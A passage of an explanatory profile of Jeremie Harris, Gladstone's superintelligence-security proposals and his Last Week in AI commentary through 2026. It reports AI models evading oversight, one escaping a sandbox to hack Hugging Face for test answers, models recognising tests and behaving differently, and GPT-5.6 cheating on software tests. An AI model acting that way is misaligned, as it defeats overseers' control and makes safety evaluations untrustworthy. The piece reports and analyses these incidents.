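Lab researchers told the brothers that a single insight might make training ten times cheaper and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Server security can't prevent that, so the brothers also want staff to be vetted. A senior researcher told them that well over half of frontier-lab researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. The brothers write that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese, including some US citizens, by threatening their relatives or property in China.

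Their most vivid example is a story about a power cut in Berkeley. Chinese students in a dormitory reportedly panicked because they could not make a compulsory check-in and feared that their families would suffer for it. The brothers heard this from a former official, whose counterintelligence colleagues had heard it from the dormitory's resident assistant. The story may well be true, but it is third-hand and does not involve AI researchers.

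Staff on a national project would have to account for their travel and their families' whereabouts, and accept constant monitoring. An executive order would let labs dismiss people who failed a background check without being sued. The brothers expect constitutional obstacles and a loss of talent, and suggest expanding a scheme that national laboratories use to hire foreigners. Jeremie Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that the Chinese people were the greatest victims of this coercion and that Chinese researchers had made amazing contributions to American AI.

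The United States has tried something similar. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after academics and civil-rights groups complained that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make immigration easier for AI scientists, and they note that a large fraction of the top researchers on an American project would have to be Chinese nationals. Suspicion based on ancestry is also poor security. The pressure the brothers describe works on people with family or assets in China. Screening by ethnicity would flag many people who have neither, and it would miss people of other ethnicities whom a foreign state could blackmail.

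### Loss of control and the chain of command

The United States might keep its superintelligence safe from China and still be unable to control it. Harris and Harris report that alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, once built, at between 10% and 80%. They base this on discussions with 12 current or former frontier-lab researchers. They give no average and no standard wording for the question, and people who worry about the problem are more likely to work on it. Still, the range shows that these researchers disagreed widely and that few of them thought the risk was small.

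The brothers add that researchers with a financial interest in a lab gave much the same answers as those without one. They take this as evidence against the theory that labs exaggerate the danger to win favourable regulation. But with only twelve people split into two groups, only a very large difference would have been noticeable.

They also cite tests in which OpenAI's models got around restrictions or tried to disable oversight, though nobody had told them to. They want several leaders with different responsibilities to approve any training run that might produce a dangerous system. They also want the project to have a technical expert on control who reports directly to its head. The government would pay for research on controlling superintelligence.

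If all this worked, a handful of people would command the most powerful technology ever built. A political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. The brothers looked to the nuclear chain of command, which also has to combine speed, secrecy and democratic accountability. Specialists told them that in some circumstances base commanders, rather than the president, have the authority to make launch decisions, subject to additional checks. An AI project could likewise let cyber operators make a few narrowly defined decisions immediately and refer the rest to someone more accountable to voters. Its designers would also have to decide how many people must independently approve a major decision, how to tell if one of them is acting under duress, and what codes or keys they should use.

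The brothers acknowledge that an AI system differs from a missile in two ways. A missile crew can choose little more than where to aim and whether to fire, whereas someone using an AI system can ask it for almost anything. The project would therefore need a way to check the instructions themselves, and the brothers leave open how that would work. A missile also cannot persuade its crew to launch it, but an AI model might be able to persuade its user to act, so they would forbid anyone to use a model alone once it became persuasive enough.

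### Delay, secure, advance

The strategy has three steps. The United States would first delay China's progress through export controls and operations against Chinese AI projects. It would then secure its own labs. It would push on towards a controlled superintelligence only after that, because any American advance may help China just as much until the labs are secure. Delay is necessary because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligence, and the brothers doubt that faster American research alone would gain enough time.

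Harris and Harris argue that a US lead would help with whichever danger worries you most. If it is weaponization, arriving second could be disastrous, because a controlled superintelligence would give its owner an insurmountable advantage. If it is loss of control, a longer lead leaves more time to develop the tools needed to keep control. If it is concentrated power, an American superintelligence might have checks on it, while one under Xi Jinping would have none.

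The first two aims conflict because they use up the same lead. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead. If it stops for a year to work on control, China catches up. If it keeps going to stay ahead, it reaches superintelligence no better prepared than it would have been without the lead. The brothers partly recognise this, and warn that pressing on without control tools could create more problems than it solves. They propose building narrow AI tools that keep China behind without being superintelligent themselves. This plan depends heavily on whether such tools are possible, and the redactions hide what they would be.

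Their argument about concentrated power has a similar weakness. They trust American institutions to restrain a secretive project, even though they argued a few pages earlier that superintelligence would cause ordinary checks and balances to fail.

The timetable is also difficult. Lab insiders told the brothers that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their lab's code, and they expected 75% by the end of the year. Many in Silicon Valley thought AI would be able to automate most software engineering within a year. Their forecast was close. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code, and AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

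It is harder to tell whether any lab reached 75% on time, because outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that they publish more about how far AI has automated their research. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job, which includes deciding what to build and checking that it works.

Progress at that speed makes it hard to secure the labs before advancing. Private companies would be far ahead by the time anyone finished a level 5 data centre, and the 2025 strategy, unlike the 2024 plan, includes no licensing agency that could make them wait.

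### Escalation or cooperation

Hendrycks and colleagues think a Manhattan Project would be dangerous even if it were well run. Satellites could easily spot it, and China would not wait for its rival either to dominate the world or to lose control of a superintelligence. They propose a stand-off called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which no power would make a bid for dominance because each would know that the others would sabotage its data centres. The Harris brothers discussed these ideas with Hendrycks and thank him in their notes, but they want to use sabotage to get ahead in the race rather than to deter everyone from racing.

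They answer the charge of escalation by arguing that the danger already exists, because any government or company building what it openly calls a superweapon will provoke a response. Some of the security specialists they interviewed thought that, on the present course, China would probably steal an American lab's nearly finished model, sabotage the lab and complete the work itself. That is a reason to protect the labs, but it does not show that attacking Chinese projects, the part of the plan most likely to start a conflict, would add nothing to the risk.

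Jeremie Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that America's ability to monitor Chinese AI work was "really terrible". If so, deterrence could fail because the United States might not notice a Chinese bid for dominance in time to threaten it.

The brothers cite China's announcement of a trillion yuan for AI infrastructure as proof that it is already racing. That is about $137 billion at the exchange rate, but they give $275 billion because a yuan buys more in China than its dollar equivalent buys in the United States. This adjustment is right for concrete and local salaries but not for imported chips, and Jeremie Harris conceded on the podcast that there was "a balance".

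The brothers reject cooperation for now. They say no national-security professional they spoke to took it seriously, and they cite Russia's violations of a missile treaty and China's nuclear build-up. Chips that could verify compliance with an agreement are years away, although a national project might help develop them. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider a treaty without verification ineffective.

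Labenz saw the same findings as reason enough to avoid a national project and try to rebuild trust with China, however slim the chances. He cited the number of weaknesses and the damage to American values that fixing them would involve. He also said that people have far more in common with the Chinese than with AIs. Others have since moved toward his view. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Jack Clark reported that about 1,337 people, including senior staff from all the major Western labs, had asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

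### From licences to a national lead

In 2022 Harris had avoided using rivalry with China to win over officials, but his whole 2025 report is framed around it. The 2024 plan would have licensed the labs and banned the largest training runs, whereas the new one makes the labs partners. The Department of Energy would probably supervise them, since most of the specialists doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, and investors would get a share of the profits. The brothers also want to exempt secure data centres from environmental review and limit lawsuits that could delay them. Instead of the treaty and international agency they proposed in 2024, they offer a distant hope of diplomacy once the technology to verify an agreement exists.

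Harris and Harris keep some of the older plan. They want tighter export controls, with lists of approved buyers replacing lists of banned ones, and they still want to protect whistleblowers. They also hope better intelligence on Chinese progress would give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all.

The idea of a state-run project was not new to them. On a lab tour for *Defense in Depth*, a researcher had taken Jeremie aside and urged him to recommend nationalising frontier AI. Better lab security appeals even to people who reject the race. In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, Mowshowitz called it his biggest agreement with Aschenbrenner and thought the case for it held even without the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument.

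Politics had also changed. Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that the new administration valued people who build things over people who urge caution. He complained that Washington had split into those who feared China and those who feared losing control of AI, though a person could reasonably believe in both dangers. Labenz objected that the two were connected, because a reckless race makes loss of control more likely. Harris replied that he meant only that the beliefs were independent, and agreed that the contradictions begin when you decide what to do about the dangers.

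## Last Week in AI and other public commentary, 2023 to 2026

Most of Harris's public commentary comes from Last Week in AI, a podcast on which he and Andrey Kurenkov discuss the latest AI news for one and a half to two hours. Kurenkov studied AI in graduate school and works at Astrocade, an AI startup. The podcast began at Skynet Today, an AI news site that still appears as the publisher on the show's Apple listing (2026). An older listing (2024) has "Lets Talk AI" in its address, which was probably an earlier title.

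Harris had joined Last Week in AI by June 2023. He was away for part of 2024, when Jon Krohn, who had interviewed him two years earlier, co-hosted episode 186. Harris returned for episode 187 that October. He was away again for much of autumn 2025, when the co-hosts included Daniel Bashir (episode 220), Krohn (episode 222) and Michelle Lee (episode 226). Kurenkov and Lee still covered a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI, and research on models that learn to sabotage, so Harris is not the only reason the show deals with security. He returned on December 5, 2025, in an episode titled "Jeremie is back!"

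Harris was still co-hosting on September 3, 2026, when he and Kurenkov recorded episode 256. Last Week in AI's radio.de listing (2026) showed no newer episode by September 22, so it is uncertain whether he was still co-hosting at the end of the year.

Episodes usually start with new products, then move to business and open-source releases, and cover research, policy and safety later. The time spent on policy and safety depends on the news. By the show's timestamps, they took up about 74 of 118 minutes in episode 254 and about 16 of 103 in the next episode. The hosts recorded episode 254 on August 9, 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents.

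### Agents in sandboxes

In Last Week in AI's *#231* (January 16, 2026), the hosts discussed Cowork, Anthropic's new desktop agent, which does office jobs such as sorting files or turning a folder of screenshots into a spreadsheet. Harris noted that Cowork combined autonomy with access to the user's computer and the web, a combination people often mention when they think about loss of control. But Anthropic ran the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and Harris called this the new gold standard for agent safety.

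He also saw it as part of Anthropic's strategy. The company had once avoided releasing the most capable models so as not to speed up the race between labs. Harris thought it had abandoned that approach and was now trying to set safety precedents that its rivals would feel pressure to copy.

Kurenkov wondered whether the release meant that the frontier labs were now confident enough in alignment to trust their agents not to do things they shouldn't. Harris said that people he talked to were fairly confident about the short term but remained pessimistic about aligning a superintelligence. He had found Anthropic's staff more worried than most because they expected powerful AI sooner.

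The short-term confidence did not last. In July an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. By August, Last Week in AI's notes listed unauthorised actions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. Some had broken out of sandboxes or exploited badly configured ones. The models were being tested, not running in Cowork on customers' computers, but the incidents show how much Harris's gold standard depends on the people who configure it.

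### Surveillance and the Pentagon

Later in January, a listener asked whether AI labs still checked for the risk of "authoritarian lockdown". Harris replied in Last Week in AI's *#232* (2026) that dictatorships have fallen because the population together had more power than the government. He said enough surveillance could make a revolt impossible, and he thought China might already be close to that point. He had the same worry about companies, because a lab that built an AI that could keep improving itself would have the power of a state. Close competition between labs did not reassure him, because one of them would still build such an AI first.

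Kurenkov doubted that physical limits would allow AI to improve itself so dramatically. He also said that authoritarian governments rely on violence, and that AI added little to it without advanced robots. Harris agreed that force was essential but said a government needs fewer guns if it knows exactly who is leading the plot against it. He added that it can also punish people in quieter ways, such as stopping a relative from starting a business.

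In August, the show covered a New York Times report on a Russian drone that had killed three Ukrainians while guided only by AI. Last Week in AI described the strike as possibly the first documented case of a fully autonomous weapon killing civilians. This weakens Kurenkov's point about violence, though a drone strike in a war is weak evidence of how a government would control its own population.

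Kurenkov made a better prediction, that a government that wanted AI for bad purposes would always find someone willing to provide it. The Pentagon was already working with several AI companies. Harris questioned whether military work was bad, given the competition with China.

A month later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of its Claude models. According to Platformer, Hegseth threatened to force the company to comply under a Korean War-era law or to label it a supply-chain risk, a term usually reserved for companies tied to hostile foreign powers. Anthropic refused. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified systems. Last Week in AI included both stories in its notes for the February 27 episode. That fits Kurenkov's prediction, although xAI's deal does not show that the Pentagon wanted the model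 for anything wrong.

The government did label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and this was the main policy story in episode 236, recorded on March 6. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* recounts that a federal judge later struck down the designation. But in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to a November briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

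### Tests that models recognise

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. Harris thought the most important safety news was that tests no longer showed what the models were really like. He said in Last Week in AI's *#235* (2026), which the show's own site lists as episode 234, that the testing organisation Apollo could not draw confident conclusions about Claude because the model was too good at detecting tests and might behave differently during them. Gladstone had worried in its 2024 report about labs gaming their tests, but a model that recognises a test can make the results unreliable even if the lab is honest.

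The hosts then argued about AI self-improvement. OpenAI had announced that early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex helped its staff debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Harris thought this was significant but hard to measure, and wanted to see how much developer time the model had replaced. Kurenkov replied that OpenAI's examples showed researchers working faster, and that the AI had not made a smarter model. He called the talk of recursive self-improvement "a nothing burger". Harris agreed that the claims were fuzzy, but warned that people could keep dismissing each step until the last part of the feedback loop closed.

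Harris's complaint about testing held up well. In June, Last Week in AI reported in its notes for episode 250 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cheated on software tests more than any earlier model. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that cheating was widespread. A model that cheats looks more capable than it is, while one that behaves well because it recognises a test looks safer than it is.

The disagreement over self-improvement was partly about definitions. In July, the hosts covered AIDE², a system its makers presented as the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. The system gives some support to Harris's warning, but Kurenkov had objected to what OpenAI's examples showed, and he could still be right about those.

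### Chips and models from China

In late 2025, the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Last Week in AI returned to the decision in January. According to the summary published with the transcript, the argument on the show was that Nvidia's output depended on packaging capacity, not on how many processors TSMC could make. If so, Chinese and American customers compete for the same packaging lines, and every H200 that goes to China may delay a chip for someone else.

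The show also discussed why Chinese labs were short of computing power. Serving users in a country of 1.4 billion people leaves them fewer chips for training and research. Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese lab overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic at less than 20%. Another episode that month covered an image model that China's Zhipu had trained entirely on Huawei chips and software. According to the show's summary, the shortage had pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient, which was narrowing the gap. Export controls can contribute to both the shortage and the efficiency gains, so neither story alone shows whether the controls are working.

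Later news fits both halves of the argument. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of computing power. That month, Last Week in AI's notes reported that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, handled more than 30% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Their low cost was attracting American businesses. The hosts also discussed security risks, including that such a model could act as an insider threat. A chip shortage evidently did not stop Chinese labs from winning foreign users, who can run open-weight models on computers outside China.

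### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Harris and Kurenkov recorded episode 248 on June 12, 2026, just before news broke that the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By episode 250, two weeks later, Anthropic had permission to give Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies. OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations, and officials were pressing Meta to submit its models for a "voluntary" review.

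Last Week in AI described all this as an emerging "de facto licensing regime" that could matter for a future treaty. The executive branch was deciding case by case, without the agency and binding rules that Gladstone had proposed in 2024. By July the show's notes mentioned concerns that oversight was inconsistent, and a dispute over whether the government had delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it. The restrictions on Anthropic ended on July 1, but in October Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

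### Commentary without a security angle

Harris often discusses subjects that have little to do with national security. He told listeners in February that OpenAI was using Cerebras chips for tasks that need very quick answers, while keeping Nvidia's for its most capable models. The Cerebras version of Codex could produce more than a thousand tokens, or pieces of words, per second.

He also explained why AI companies want to design their own chips. If a supplier sells a chip for $30,000 at a 50% margin, a lab that could make it for the same $15,000 as the supplier would halve its spending on chips. The lab would still save money if it were somewhat less efficient than the supplier. OpenAI unveiled its own chip, Jalapeño, four months later. OpenAI will save less than the lab in Harris's example, because it developed the chip with Broadcom and has TSMC manufacture it, and both companies expect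 a profit too.

Harris does not always argue for caution. In January, Google removed some AI-written health summaries after an investigation found dangerous errors, including advice that patients with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty food. Harris accepted that the mistakes could be serious, but objected that nobody had counted the lives that good summaries might save. He compared this to judging self-driving cars only by their crashes. He had no figure for the benefits either, so his argument supports measuring the benefits more than keeping the summaries.

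### Other audiences

In 2023 Harris was a guest on the podcast of The Gradient, an AI magazine. He and Edouard have also made their case to Joe Rogan's much larger general audience, most recently in April 2025, the month they published *America's Superintelligence Project*. In February 2026 he was one of several guests on a programme of The Cognitive Revolution, along with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. StationLM's *Jeremy Harris* lists the programme's subjects as recursive self-improvement, automated AI research and AI for cancer treatment.

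Harris has long adapted his argument to his listeners, as he did in his early briefings for officials. He goes into more detail with Kurenkov, who knows the technology and often disagrees with him. When they discussed self-improvement in January 2026, Harris cited Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to process information. Today's computers use far more than that minimum, so in theory AI has much room to improve.

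But Harris said that people like him could not rely on this theoretical limit and had to explain how much more an AI could do through better software alone, on the hardware that exists at the time, such as Nvidia's GB200 systems. This standard is more demanding than that of the paperclip story, which assumes the machine's abilities. Harris believed the hardware left enough room for very large gains. He did not try to prove this in that episode, and suggested a separate episode on the subject.

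### Gladstone's business and Harris's sources

Gladstone sells AI briefings and training to the US government, and Harris comments on what that government should do about AI. He therefore has commercial reasons both to stress the dangers and to avoid offending agencies that might hire the firm.

Harris's job is no secret on the show. In Last Week in AI's *#200*, he introduced himself as co-founder of "an AI national security company", and the episode notes give a Gladstone email address for feedback. In his shorter introductions in early 2026, he mentioned Gladstone and national security but not that the government pays the firm, which a new listener would need to know when he discusses the Pentagon or export controls. The show also has commercial interests, having brought back sponsors in February 2026. Kurenkov said he would try to keep them mostly to AI and technology companies.

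In return, listeners hear from someone who regularly talks to people inside the labs. When asked in January who was working on the danger of authoritarian rule, Harris said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had governance teams, while xAI, as far as he knew, did not. He added that some of these teams had turned to more immediate problems, such as unemployment, a change that companies rarely advertise.

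Listeners usually can't check these reports because Harris does not name his sources. He can also generalise too far. While discussing children's use of chatbots, he said that everybody at the frontier of AI distrusted the technology with their own children's emotional development, which private conversations could not establish. His account of Anthropic has more support. He said in January that its staff were unusually worried about what was coming, and in June Last Week in AI covered the company's call for a global pause in AI development, in which it cited the risk of self-improvement.
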